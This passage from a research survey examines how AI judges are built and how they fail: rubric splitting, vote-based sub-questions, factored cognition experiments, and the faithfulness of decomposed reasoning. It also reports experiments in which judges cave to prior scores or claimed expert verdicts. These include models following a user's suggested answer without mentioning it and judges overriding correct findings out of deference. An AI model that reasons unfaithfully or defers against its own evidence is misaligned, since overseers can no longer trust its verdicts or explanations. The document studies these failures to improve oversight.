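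| Material | GPT-4o, whole | GPT-4o, combined | Llama, whole | Llama, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays, topic 1 | 0.387 | 0.401 | 0.571 | 0.470 |
| Essays, topic 4 | 0.687 | 0.682 | 0.699 | 0.707 |
| Essays, topic 6 | 0.644 | 0.644 | 0.680 | 0.671 |
| Responses to instructions | 0.585 | 0.459 | 0.578 | 0.424 |

Combined ratings did not consistently agree better with people's, and they did clearly worse on responses to instructions, where the combined rating was the share of yes-or-no requirements that a response met. Huynh and colleagues suggest that this share doesn't reflect how much each requirement matters. For example, a summary written in English instead of the requested French may be useless to its reader, but it still scores 80% if it meets the other four of its five requirements.

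The human ratings support this explanation. The same three experts rated each response overall and answered the yes-or-no questions, but their overall ratings and their shares of "yes" answers agreed at only 0.53 to 0.55. Even a model that copied all the experts' yes-or-no answers would therefore have failed to reproduce their overall ratings under this rule.

The rule for comparing essays was stricter. Under Pareto dominance, one essay counts as better than another only if it scores at least as high on every criterion and higher on at least one. This avoids choosing weights, but it can't rank two essays when each scores higher on a different criterion. The criteria also didn't quite match the overall rating, because those for topic 1 included spelling and grammar, which the people giving overall ratings had been told to ignore. An essay with a much stronger argument but slightly worse spelling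 therefore can't count as better.

### Voting over sub-questions

*SESSE* (Lee, Delgeanu and Youssef, 2026) replaces a single choice between two responses with a vote over many small questions. The system first collects cases the judge got wrong and has the judge write questions that might have prevented the errors. Each question starts with a condition and then asks which response better satisfies some property. For a new pair, the judge selects the relevant groups of questions and answers A, B or "not applicable" to each question, and the response with more votes wins.

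| Judge | Whole judgment | Vote over sub-questions | Pairs with a tied vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.5% | 93.3% | 3.5% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 88.0% | 82.0% | 2.6% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 69.8% | 66.3% | 21.3% |

Voting was less accurate for all three judges, although the difference for Gemini 2.5 Flash was not statistically significant. These accuracies exclude ties, which favours voting. Settling ties by coin toss would have widened the gap from 1.2 to 1.8 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 3.5 to 6.3 points for Qwen. With ten questions per group, the method also needed about 282 calls for each pair, though two questions per group were enough for the strongest judge.

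The choice of questions affects the combined verdict, because several questions about the same thing give it several votes. Qwen's accuracy was highest with three questions per group and fell with more, which Lee and colleagues attribute to redundant questions from one dominant group. Accuracy also depends on whether the questions are relevant to the request. On dangerous requests that a chatbot should refuse, explicit questions about safety raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 75.9% to 91.5%. But the judge also applied such questions to harmless requests that only sounded dangerous, and its accuracy on those fell by about a quarter.

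The main benefit is a record of which questions decided the result. A developer could also use tied votes to choose which pairs to send to a person, since Gemini 2.5 Flash's whole judgment was right on only 69.5% of the tied pairs.

### What no part measures

No rule for combining partial verdicts can account for a flaw that none of them recorded. Lee and colleagues trace most of their method's losses on code and reasoning to properties that their small questions couldn't capture, such as whether a program compiles or a derivation is correct from start to finish.

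Flaws can also be worse together than apart. Suppose the ibuprofen reply recommends the highest dose in one paragraph and a month of daily use in another. Each flaw might lower its score by a point, but the combination could be dangerous. A weighted sum adds the two penalties and has no term for the combination. The developer could write a criterion for each pair of flaws, but ten possible flaws make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three.

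A single fatal error causes a similar problem. A reply could meet all twelve criteria in its rubric and also tell the man to stop taking lisinopril. If no criterion covers that advice, the reply gets full marks, even under a rule where one failed criterion fails the whole reply.

Defenders of splitting can answer that a final call should read the whole reply and be able to overrule the score. Some evidence supports this. In most of the comparisons by Huynh and colleagues, and in all three by Lee and colleagues, the whole judgment did at least as well as the combined one, so reading everything at once probably preserves something that the parts or the rule lose. But the final call in Farzi's experiment also read each passage in full, and its label was too high in 92% of the cases where it was wrong by two levels or more. That call was choosing a general relevance label, which is a different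 task from looking for one disqualifying error. None of these experiments tested a final check that could only veto.

Such a check would also raise false alarms. Suppose 20 replies in 1,000 contain a fatal error that the rubric misses, and the final check catches 70% of them but wrongly rejects 5% of the other replies. It would stop 14 dangerous replies and 49 acceptable ones. A developer would do better to have a person review those 63 replies than to reject them automatically.

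## Answering sub-questions without seeing the whole

With a rubric or a list of claims, a developer knows in advance where to divide a judgment. Many judgments have no such list. To decide whether a long legal argument holds, someone first has to work out which smaller questions would settle it. The people or models who answer those questions may never see the argument itself.

### A tree of small questions

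Ought explains factored cognition with a thought experiment. A person has 15 minutes to answer a hard question but can hand up to 100 tasks to fast copies of themselves, who also get 15 minutes each. If each of those copies can call on 100 more, 10,101 workers do about 2,500 hours of thinking in total, although nobody works longer than 15 minutes or needs to understand the whole problem.

The ibuprofen reply makes a much smaller tree. The question at the top is whether the man can safely follow the advice. The call that handles it reads neither his message nor the reply, but asks three sub-questions, each in a separate call:

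1. "What does the man say about his health?" This call reads only his message, and answers that he has back pain and takes lisinopril.
2. "What does the reply tell him to take?" This call reads only the reply, and answers that it recommends ibuprofen at the labelled dose for five days.
3. "Is that course safe for someone who takes that drug?" This call reads only the first two answers. It asks one more question, whether ibuprofen interacts with lisinopril, and learns that the combination can harm the kidneys. It answers "not without asking a pharmacist first".

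The top call turns the third answer into a verdict. A person could check any of these steps in a minute or two. But if the man had also mentioned an old kidney problem and the first call left it out, no call further up the tree could detect the omission.

Ought contrasts outcome-based supervision, in which people judge only a model's final result, with process-based supervision, in which they judge the steps. Judging the result is hard when it is a 300-page safety analysis. Ought hoped that someone who can't evaluate a large piece of work could still evaluate any single step in it. Ought also wanted training data. If people record how they think as explicit actions in narrow contexts, a model can learn to imitate those actions, and a developer can then apply the model repeatedly to build larger trees.

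Answering sub-questions without seeing the whole works only if correct small steps add up to a correct answer and somebody looks at any bad step. Random checks give little protection. If one step in a tree of 1,000 is bad, checking 50 at random finds it 5% of the time. Debate addresses this by assigning an opponent to point out the bad step.

### Film reviews, one step at a time

In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) tested whether people's judgments of an argument's small steps can be combined into a sound judgment of the whole. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either clearly true or clearly false, with at least 90% confidence. The expert then argued for the claim, even if it was false, using subclaims and short quotes from the review. A second expert added quotes meant to undermine each step.

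Each participant judged one step without seeing the review or the other steps. Some saw the main claim and its subclaims, and estimated how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others saw one subclaim with its quotes and estimated how likely it was to be true. The argument passed only if the participants' combined estimate for every step was above a threshold.

The analysis covered 49 arguments and 2,722 judgments, with at least four people judging each step. Ought compared the full arguments with a shorter version, in which quotes directly supported the main claim, and with the claim alone.

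| What participants judged | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| Claim and quotes | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Claim, subclaims and quotes | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Rejecting every claim would have been 51% accurate, so the participants did distinguish some good arguments from bad ones. They were better at finding very weak steps than at confirming sound arguments. With a fairly cautious method of combining the estimates, nine arguments for false claims contained a step rated below 25%, compared with one for a true claim.

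The figures in the table are the most favourable ones, because Ought chose the threshold and how to combine estimates after seeing the data, separately for each row. For the full arguments, taking roughly the lowest estimate for each step worked best. With about 32 estimates per argument, a single very sceptical participant could reject a claim. Three other reasonable-looking settings gave accuracies of 67%, 59% and 55%.

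The settings mattered so much because participants disagreed widely about the same step. Ought called the method brittle in its current form, even for arguments of one to five steps. The results don't show that adding subclaims helped, since the difference between the last two rows was small and participants who judged subclaims could see somewhat more text.

The experts chose claims that suited short arguments, which made the test fairly easy. They were also Ought employees who knew the experiment's purpose. But vague instructions may have caused some of the disagreement, so better training might have made the participants more consistent.

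### What a quote leaves behind

One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotes described the activists as "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". The reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, which is clear from the full review. It mentions, for example, that one of them has finished college. But the evidence was spread over perhaps 5,000 characters, and the second expert had only about 200 characters for a rebuttal.

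Ought describes such cases with probabilities: the claim can have a probability above 0.6 given the quotes alone, but below 0.1 given the quotes and the full review. A participant who accepts the step has made no mistake, based on what they can see. Adding participants wouldn't help, because they would all read the same misleading quotes.

Other errors came from gaps in the argument. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political message had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread, but the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, not its political message. Participants overlooked the gap, and the second expert couldn't point it out because the rules allowed only quotes as rebuttals, and there was no quote to show that something was missing.

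True claims failed for a related reason. A short quote can't convey the overall effect of a longer passage, such as two paragraphs of a review that show a film is inventive without calling it inventive. Ought proposed larger trees for these cases, so that the argument could include more of the text.

### A word that changes meaning between steps

A chain of steps can also fail even when every step is valid and no quote is misleading. Suppose a model defends the ibuprofen reply in three steps, and a different person checks each step.

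| Step | What "safe" means to the checker | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Shops sell ibuprofen without a prescription because it is safe at the labelled dose. | Safe for most adults | Valid |
| Ibuprofen is safe at the labelled dose, and the reply recommends that dose, so the recommended course is safe. | Whatever it means in the premise | Valid |
| The recommended course is safe, so the man can start it today without asking anyone. | Safe for this man | Valid |

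The first step establishes that ibuprofen is safe for most adults, but the third is correct only if ibuprofen is safe for a man who takes lisinopril. No step connects the two, so checking each step separately wouldn't reveal the gap. A reader who saw all three steps and the man's message could easily notice it.

A more carefully designed tree would pass on definitions as well as answers. If the first answer were "safe for adults who take no interacting drugs", the third checker would have reason to check what else the man takes. This works only if whoever writes the first answer realises, without having seen the man's message, that the qualification will matter.

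*Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (2025) offers a partial remedy for mathematical reasoning. A model first identifies which earlier steps each new step depends on. It then checks the step's arithmetic on its own and its logic against only those earlier steps. In the ibuprofen example, a checker that saw the first and third steps together would be more likely to notice that the meaning of "safe" had changed. But the model may still fail to identify a connection, such as the relevance of the man's other drug.

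### Separate contexts and faithful reasoning

Isolation can also be an advantage, because a call can't be influenced by information it isn't given. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, using a model built on the same base as Claude 1.3. Reasoning is faithful to the extent that it reflects how the model reached its answer. A judge can write a sensible explanation for a grade that was based on something else, such as the user's stated opinion, and anyone who reviews only the explanation would be misled.

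The model answered 1,200 multiple-choice questions in three ways:

- **Chain of thought:** the model reasoned step by step in one context before answering.
- **Decomposition in one context:** it wrote sub-questions and answered them one after another, still in the same context.
- **Decomposition in separate contexts:** it wrote sub-questions, and a new call answered each without seeing the original question. The model could then revise its list of sub-questions using the answers. A final call read the original question and all the sub-answers.

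For example, to decide whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore, the third method asked two isolated calls when each band had formed.

Nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly, so Radhakrishnan and colleagues used indirect tests. First, they cut the reasoning short at each step and checked whether the model gave the same answer as it did with the full reasoning. If it did, the remaining steps probably had little effect on the answer. Second, they inserted a mistake into one step, had the model continue from there, and counted how often the final answer changed. Third, they added a misleading cue to the prompt, either a user's suggestion of a wrong answer or a set of worked examples in which the correct answer was always "A". A fall in accuracy suggested that the cue had influenced the answer, although the model never mentioned it in the reasoning they inspected.

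| Measure | Chain of thought | Sub-questions, one context | Sub-questions, separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Dependence on the full reasoning (higher is more faithful) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by an inserted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Change in accuracy when the user suggests a wrong answer | -21.3 points | -29.1 points | -9.2 points |
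| Change in accuracy when all examples have answer "A" | -1.2 points | -2.8 points | +2.1 points |

The two kinds of decomposition differ only in whether the sub-questions share a context, so the table helps separate the effect of isolation from that of writing sub-questions. Isolation accounts for the protection against the user's suggestion, since the model followed the suggestion more with sub-questions in one context than with ordinary reasoning. The protection was incomplete, probably because the final call still included the suggestion.

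By contrast, the sub-question format alone, without any isolation, produced about 80% of the increase in sensitivity to mistakes over chain of thought. This measure is also the least reliable. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) argues that such tests partly measure where the answer appears in the reasoning, since models tend to follow an answer stated in the text even when their own correct calculation contradicts it. The last sub-answer often comes close to stating the final answer, so a mistake there may have an especially large effect.

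Sensitivity to mistakes in sub-answers is not always desirable, because a judge that notices a false sub-answer and disregards it will often give a better verdict than one that relies on it. Separate contexts made the final answer depend more on the sub-answers, which makes it easier to trace, but they also lowered accuracy by 4.2 points compared with chain of thought, or about 50 of the 1,200 questions. Some sub-questions made no sense without the original question, and the model sometimes repeated them unchanged after getting no useful answer.

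### Newer models gain less from isolation

No one seems to have repeated the full three-way faithfulness comparison with models trained to reason before answering. Other research gives reasons to expect different results. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier test in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than their ordinary counterparts, though the test used only one kind of hint. *RFEval* (2026) found that reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers, can make reasoning less faithful. A model may therefore become more accurate without its explanations becoming more trustworthy.

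The closest recent counterpart, *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), measured accuracy instead. It tested nine models on 1,433 multi-step factual questions, without a search engine. One question was which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital. The plan for answering it has three sub-questions: which countries were the founders, what their capitals are, and which capital is furthest north. A person had checked every plan, so a bad division of the question couldn't cause an error.

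Each model answered directly, followed the whole plan in one call, or answered each sub-question in a separate call that included neither the original question nor the rest of the plan. The table shows the average results across the six question sets, with each set weighted equally.

| Model | Direct answer | Plan in one call | Separate calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 16.9% | +9.9 points | +7.2 points |
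| Llama-3.3-70B | 40.2% | +11.5 points | +11.4 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5% | +0.6 points | -3.1 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 72.6% | +0.3 points | -3.7 points |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 did worse on all six question sets with separate calls than when they followed the plan in one call. Newer models now outperform both, and the trend gives no reason to expect separate calls to help the newer models more. Part of the smaller models' gain may come from worked examples, which the planned prompts included and the direct prompt didn't.

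The decomposed answer can still serve as a check on the direct one, which is more likely to be wrong when the two disagree. For GPT-5.1, disagreement with the one-call plan separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.81, depending on the question set. Asking the model whether it was sure gave 0.61 to 0.74. Averaged over all nine models, the check used 5.6 times as many tokens as a direct answer.

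Disagreement doesn't show which answer to use, though. When stronger models' direct and planned answers disagreed, both were wrong in 67% of the cases Madhwal and colleagues examined. Comparing the answers also can't reveal a mistake that a model makes both ways. A developer could use the method to choose which verdicts a person should review, but not to correct them automatically.

### What a short message has to carry

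Whether isolation helps probably depends on how much one part needs to know about the others. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?*, give a formula for this. Let M be everything one worker has read and written, m the short message it passes on, X the next worker's instructions and Y the right result for the next task. The useful information lost in the message is

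Δ = I(M;Y|X) − I(m;Y|X),

and the benefit of passing on only the message is

G = H(M|m) − βΔ.

H(M|m) measures how much material the message leaves out. The weight β is how much losing useful information hurts a model relative to how much a shorter context helps it. Yu and colleagues argue that β is larger for stronger models, which can find what they need in a cluttered context.

If the message can be any length, it can contain everything, and separate contexts no longer differ from shared ones. The inequality that Tran and Kiela use covers the harm of leaving something out, and this formula adds the possible benefit. The formula is more useful for explaining results than for predicting them, because Yu and colleagues did not measure β and because it treats every omission as a benefit, even when the omitted material could have helped.

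Their experiments ran the same sequence of smaller tasks in two ways, either with a model that kept the whole history in view or with workers that each had a separate context and received only a short message. These tasks involve planning and action rather than judgment, but the comparison tests isolation without changing how the task is divided. The table shows the gain from using separate contexts, in percentage points.

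| Task | What the next worker needs | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and moving household objects in a simulation | Where the object is | +19.4 | +15.7 | +2.3 |
| Travel plans: common-sense checks | Very little | +1.1 | +18.3 | +2.8 |
| Travel plans: fixed constraints | The rest of the itinerary | +1.7 | +16.1 | -23.3 |
| Office tasks | Exact names, times and earlier results | -0.5 | -8.6 | -1.4 |

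The contrast is clearest in the travel plans, because one system produced both rows. Separate contexts slightly improved the strongest model's local choices, such as suitable restaurants and transport, but made its plans much worse at meeting constraints on the whole trip. The office tasks fit the theory less well, because the strongest model's performance fell less than GPT-4o-mini's.

Even the strongest model's gains from isolation may depend partly on the baseline. On the household tasks, its isolated workers succeeded 89.5% of the time, while a single agent with no imposed plan succeeded 90.3% of the time. So isolation mostly offset the drop in performance caused by imposing a plan.

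Leaving the man's message out of the sub-question calls therefore does little to help judge the ibuprofen reply. The message is short, so including it adds almost no clutter, and without it the model may miss the one fact that matters. Isolation makes more sense when the model might copy a user's opinion, or when the material is too long for it to use well.

### Can hard problems be divided at all?

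Critics of factored cognition argue that the examples above understate the difficulty. Whoever hands over a sub-question has to state it precisely enough for a person with no background to answer it usefully. For a hard problem, doing that may require most of the understanding that the division was meant to make unnecessary.

They give examples from ordinary organisations. Ten engineers can design something that none of them could design alone, but they constantly explain things to each other and end up with overlapping knowledge of the whole project. A problem with a laser may be easiest to solve by changing the software, but an expert who received only the laser question would never suggest that. A business owner and a lawyer who both mean well will often write a worse contract than a business owner who knows the law.

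Ought also tried having people solve programming puzzles in a relay, where each person worked for a few minutes and left notes for the next. According to a critic who heard about it from a participant, people spent most of their turns catching up, until someone ignored the notes and solved the puzzle alone. One defender of the approach had predicted that such short turns would fail and thought 30-minute turns would have been more promising.

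*Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) gives smaller examples from a task in which an AI agent reviews a company's software subscriptions. Converting every contract to a monthly cost makes them easier to compare but hides that one renews automatically next week. Cancelling a cheap, rarely used tool saves money but breaks a connection that another tool needs. Each step achieves its own goal, so someone who checked only that step would approve it.

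Defenders reply that models differ from employees. Copies of one model don't compete for promotion, and a developer has to work out a good procedure for dividing tasks only once before thousands of copies can follow it. The lack of competition matters less than the reusable procedure, because even a cooperative worker can't use information they never received. Shared aims also don't prevent persuasive mistakes from spreading. If each level passes up the answers that sound most convincing, the answer that reaches the top of a large tree may be very convincing but wrong.

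Three proposals try to keep more of the needed information available.

**Larger trees.** Ought hoped that deeper arguments, perhaps with five levels, could cover indirect evidence and whole collections of books. But small errors add up over many steps, as they do over many criteria. If each claim has three subclaims, a five-level argument has 121 steps. If checkers are 99% accurate on each step, their errors are independent, and every step must pass, a sound argument passes only about 30% of the time. A larger tree needs a rule that tolerates some rejected steps or much more reliable checkers than the film experiment had.

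A sub-question can include a link to the source so that whoever answers it can look up what they need. Ought built a prototype called Mosaic that supports this. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) describes a more recent version, in which the full prompt is stored as a variable in a programming environment and the model writes code to inspect parts of it or send them to further calls. With a link to the film review, a participant could have looked up the activists' ages, but they would still have had to suspect that "kids" was misleading. Reading the source would also take a lot of time if every participant had to do it.

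**Learned decompositions.** A model can learn where to divide a problem instead of following a fixed plan. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) describes models that open a new context for a subproblem, solve it there and return only the answer. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) studies how to train such models. Training could teach a model to ask questions that make sense on their own, which models often failed to do in 2023. But the parent context still receives only the answer, so a supervisor has to look for any doubtful assumption in the record of the separate context.

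*Decompose, Don't Expand* (2026) reports that nine models, from one with 494 million parameters to a leading commercial model, got identical scores on the parts of a task that the system had broken down. But on the one task that couldn't be broken down, scores still depended on the strength of the model. A weak model can evidently be enough once someone has found a good way to divide the task.

The difficult cases matter most for overseeing advanced AI, because easy divisions elsewhere don't help much if one essential part of a safety argument can't be divided. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) treats which tasks can usefully be divided as an open question. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers research tasks with no clear test of success and finds it unclear whether dividing them, or any related method of oversight, would work. Ought's comparison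 needs an expert who can read the whole text and say what the right answer was. That is possible for a film review, but may not be for research of this kind.

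## Showing a judge an earlier verdict

Separate calls keep outside influences away from a judgment only if the developer doesn't carry one call's conclusions into the next. Many systems do this. Suppose a judge gives the ibuprofen reply 2 out of 5 and the chatbot revises it. The request to grade the revision may then include the line "Prior score: 2". Similarly, a stronger model may review messages that still carry labels from a cheap model. A judge's earlier ratings can also affect its later ones within a single response, but the developer could leave out a verdict that comes from a different call.

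A number someone has just seen can influence their next estimate, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In one experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations, just after a wheel of fortune had stopped at 10 or 65. The estimates were 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65. Unlike the number on the wheel, an earlier grade may be evidence about the work, so a judge that takes it into account isn't necessarily making a mistake.

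### Random prior scores on 20 texts

Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested prior scores that contained no information. They had GPT-5.2 write 20 answers of decent but not outstanding quality, five each for summarization, code review, creative writing and factual questions. Eight models then graded every answer from 0 to 5, with 4 as the threshold for acceptance, under three conditions:

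- **No metadata:** the judge saw the task, the answer and the rubric.
- **Revision:** the prompt added that the answer was a revision.
- **Prior score:** the prompt added that the answer was a revision, which attempt it was (from 1 to 4), and a prior score.

The answer never changed. The prior score was a random number between 0 and 3.99, but the prompt presented it as a real evaluation. Kapetanovic and colleagues kept it below 4 to imitate a system in which only rejected work comes back for another round. They tested four levels of sampling randomness and made 100 calls for each combination of model, answer, condition and level. Of the 192,000 calls, 185,271 returned a usable score.

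| Judge | Change in score with a prior score | Change in acceptance rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | -0.706 | -22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | -0.411 | -14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | -0.269 | -4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | -0.254 | -3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | -0.233 | -8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | -0.072 | -5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | -0.025 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | -0.009 | +4.2 |

Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores with metadata than without it, although the effect was barely distinguishable from zero for Gemma and the largest Llama. In a system that sends rejected drafts back for revision, Claude would have rejected many answers that it accepted without metadata.

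Model size didn't predict the effect. Two commercial models had the largest drops, and among the three Llama models the smallest changed most and the middle one least. The kind of task mattered more. Scores fell by 0.28 to 0.34 points on average for creative writing, factual answers and summaries, but by only 0.05 for code review. The study used only 20 answers, one per task. The large number of calls makes the results precise for those answers but doesn't show how far they apply to others. All eight models are more than a year old.

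### Does the number matter, or only its presence?

Kapetanovic and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 scored one piece of creative writing lower when it saw a prior score, but by almost the same amount whether that score was 1, 2, 3 or 3.9. If it had simply moved toward the number it saw, a 1 should have lowered the new score more than a 3.9. The average score was 5.00 without metadata, 4.80 with the revision notice and 4.36 with a prior score. The probability that the score would begin with a 4 instead of a 5 rose from 7% to almost 100% when the prompt included the prior score and its accompanying metadata.

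One plausible explanation is that GPT-4.1 treated any score below 4 as a sign that an earlier judge had rejected the text. But Kapetanovic and colleagues had chosen this text because the effect on it was strong. On a summary, the same model did respond to the value of the prior score. Each extra point raised the new score by about 0.27, so a prior score of 3.9 led to a grade nearly 0.8 points higher than a prior score of 1. The smallest Llama model partly repeated GPT-4.1's pattern on the first text, while the two larger ones hardly reacted to the prior score. The evidence that the presence of a prior score matters more than its value therefore comes mostly from one model and one text.

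The experiment also can't separate the effect of the prior score from that of the other metadata. The prompts with a prior score also gave an attempt number, and a judge might think less of a text that needed four attempts. Testing a prompt with an irrelevant number in the same place would help to separate these effects. No judge saw a high prior score, either. A judge that moves its grade toward the prior score and a judge that distrusts all resubmitted work would both have graded lower here, but a prior score of 5 would affect them differently.

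Part of the drop could occur simply because a text that already gets 5 out of 5 can only go down. That doesn't explain all of the drop, because scores also fell by an average of 0.23 points where the judge's usual score was between 3 and 4.5.

### Wrong labels in a compliance system

Kapetanovic and colleagues also used 441 real cases from a system that checks messaging campaigns for compliance. People had labelled each case as compliant, drifting or prohibited. An older classifier, built on Llama-3-8B, had labelled 219 of the cases correctly and 222 incorrectly. GPT-4.1 then reviewed all 441.

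Without metadata, GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of the classifier's errors (48 cases). It corrected 23.0% when it saw only the revision notice, but 11.3% (25 cases) when it also saw the classifier's wrong label. Since the notice alone didn't reduce corrections, the label probably caused most of the drop, though the prompt changed in other ways too.

Kapetanovic and colleagues attached a randomly chosen wrong label to each of the 219 cases the classifier had got right. GPT-4.1's accuracy on these cases fell from 76.3% without a label to 68.5% with the wrong one. It switched to the wrong label it was shown in 17 (10.2%) of the 167 cases it had originally judged correctly.

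Every label in these tests was wrong, so the results measure what bad labels cost and can't show what good ones would have contributed.

### Judges that can check for themselves

A judge that can look up the facts should have less reason to rely on someone else's opinion. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested this with judges that had tools. An AI agent first attempted a task, such as moving customer records into a database or fixing a bug. The judge could then read a log of the agent's work and, depending on the task, run code, query the database or search the web before deciding whether the agent had succeeded. Automatic checks determined the correct verdict.

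Each judge assessed each task three times, and the majority counted as its verdict. It then assessed the task three more times with a note in its instructions claiming that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and confidently reached the opposite verdict. The verdict attributed to the expert was therefore correct only when the judge's own verdict had been wrong.

| Judge | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected | Accuracy without the note | Accuracy with the note |
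|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 287 of 747 (38%) | 150 of 232 (65%) | 76.3% | 62.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 196 of 691 (28%) | 120 of 289 (42%) | 70.5% | 62.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 169 of 707 (24%) | 126 of 273 (46%) | 72.1% | 67.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78 of 731 (11%) | 81 of 247 (33%) | 74.7% | 75.1% |

Opus 4.7 was the most accurate judge without the note and the least accurate with it. The note affected Sonnet 4.6 the least, but in two of the five sets of tasks Sonnet 4.6 was judging its own work, which may have made it less likely to change its verdict there.

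To find out why correct verdicts changed, Brown and colleagues had a panel of three models compare the judge's runs with and without the note. For the two Claude judges, 67 to 75% of the harmful changes were cases of over-trust, in which the judge investigated properly, reached the right conclusion and then overrode it. In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 customer records had arrived in the database, wrote "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence", and marked the work as failed.

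The other two judges more often invented a reason to agree with the note or stopped investigating too soon. In one example of stopping early, an agent had analysed 12 made-up employees instead of the roughly 300,000 in the real database. Without a note, the judge checked the real tables and discovered this. With a note that the work was complete, it made 11 tool calls instead of 30 and never checked the tables.

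More investigation didn't reliably stop the judges from changing correct verdicts. The Claude judges did so more often in runs where they took more steps, while the other two judges did so less often. The Claude result doesn't show that investigating makes a judge more deferential, since a difficult task may both require more steps and leave more room for doubt.

The wording of the note mattered a lot. In a separate test, Sonnet 4.6 had to say which types of error a failed attempt contained, and the note named every type on the list. Brown and colleagues measured how many of the types that Sonnet hadn't reported on its own it now reported:

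- When the note came from a domain expert, Sonnet added 80% of them, compared with 38% when it came from an earlier model judge.
- When an automated checker described the errors as definite, Sonnet added 62%, compared with 22% when it described them as possible.
- When an expert's note asserted that the errors were present, Sonnet added 46 to 65%, depending on the phrasing. When the note only asked Sonnet to check for them, it added 22 to 24%.

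Judges reversed 11% of correct verdicts even after a remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work, compared with 31% after the expert's note. These are averages over judges and sets of tasks, and some of the 11% may be ordinary variation between runs.

### When following an earlier verdict is rational

Suppose the ibuprofen reply is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and two judges each give the right verdict 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right 64% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time. When they agree, they are right with probability 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 94%. When they disagree, which happens 32% of the time, each is equally likely to be right.

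If the second judge copies the first, they always agree, and their shared verdict is right only 80% of the time. If it copies half the time and judges independently the other half, the verdicts they agree on are right about 86% of the time. A developer who sees two matching verdicts can't tell which of these situations produced them.

Copying the first verdict may still give the second judge its best chance of being right. If the first judge is right 90% of the time and the second 70%, the first is right in 79% of their disagreements. A second judge that knew this should always follow the first, but then the developer could save money by skipping the second call.

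The second judge has less reason to defer when it has better evidence. If an expert is right 90% of the time and a database query is right 99% of the time, the query is right in 92% of the cases where they conflict. The judge that counted all 200 records should therefore have trusted its own count. Deferring to an expert makes more sense when the decision depends on a debatable reading of the requirements.

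By this standard, the experiment by Brown and colleagues probably overstates the harm that a real expert's opinion would do. Their note was right only when the judge had been wrong, which was 24 to 30% of the time. A competent expert would be right much more often. In many automated systems, though, the earlier verdict comes from a cheaper model rather than an expert.

Like the nine-model panel described earlier, even very accurate judges can share errors without seeing each other's verdicts. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judged which response was better in 400 pairs. Each was right 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If two judges were each 80% accurate and their errors had that correlation, a verdict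 they agreed on would be right about 85% of the time, compared with 94% if their errors were independent.

In a more extreme case, from the compliance data, GPT-4.1 gave the same label as the classifier in 313 of the 441 cases without seeing the classifier's labels, and 146 of those shared labels were wrong. When the two models agreed, they were right only 53% of the time, hardly better than the classifier's own 50%. Hiding the first verdict prevents copying, but a second judge that tends to make the same mistakes still provides little confirmation.

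### Earlier marks can help human raters

People who rate the same work often disagree, partly because each of them misses things. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) found that seeing earlier ratings can help. Professional translators marked errors in machine translations, then reviewed existing marks, which were either their own, a colleague's or a model's. They could change or delete any mark and add new ones.

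Riley and colleagues had no definitive list of errors, so they measured quality by how often separate raters agreed on which of two translations was better. For translations from English to German, agreement rose from about 57% to 65%. The raters being compared worked from different sets of marks, so shared marks can't explain the increase. Most of the benefit came from finding errors that the first pass had missed. Translators who reviewed a colleague's marks kept 62 to 67% of them unchanged and added more than half as many new ones. Reviewing one's own marks also helped, so part of the gain came from taking a second look.

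Marks from a model improved the ratings too, without taking more of the translators' time. Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) similarly found in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* that pre-filled marks cut the time per error from 71 to 31 seconds without lowering quality.

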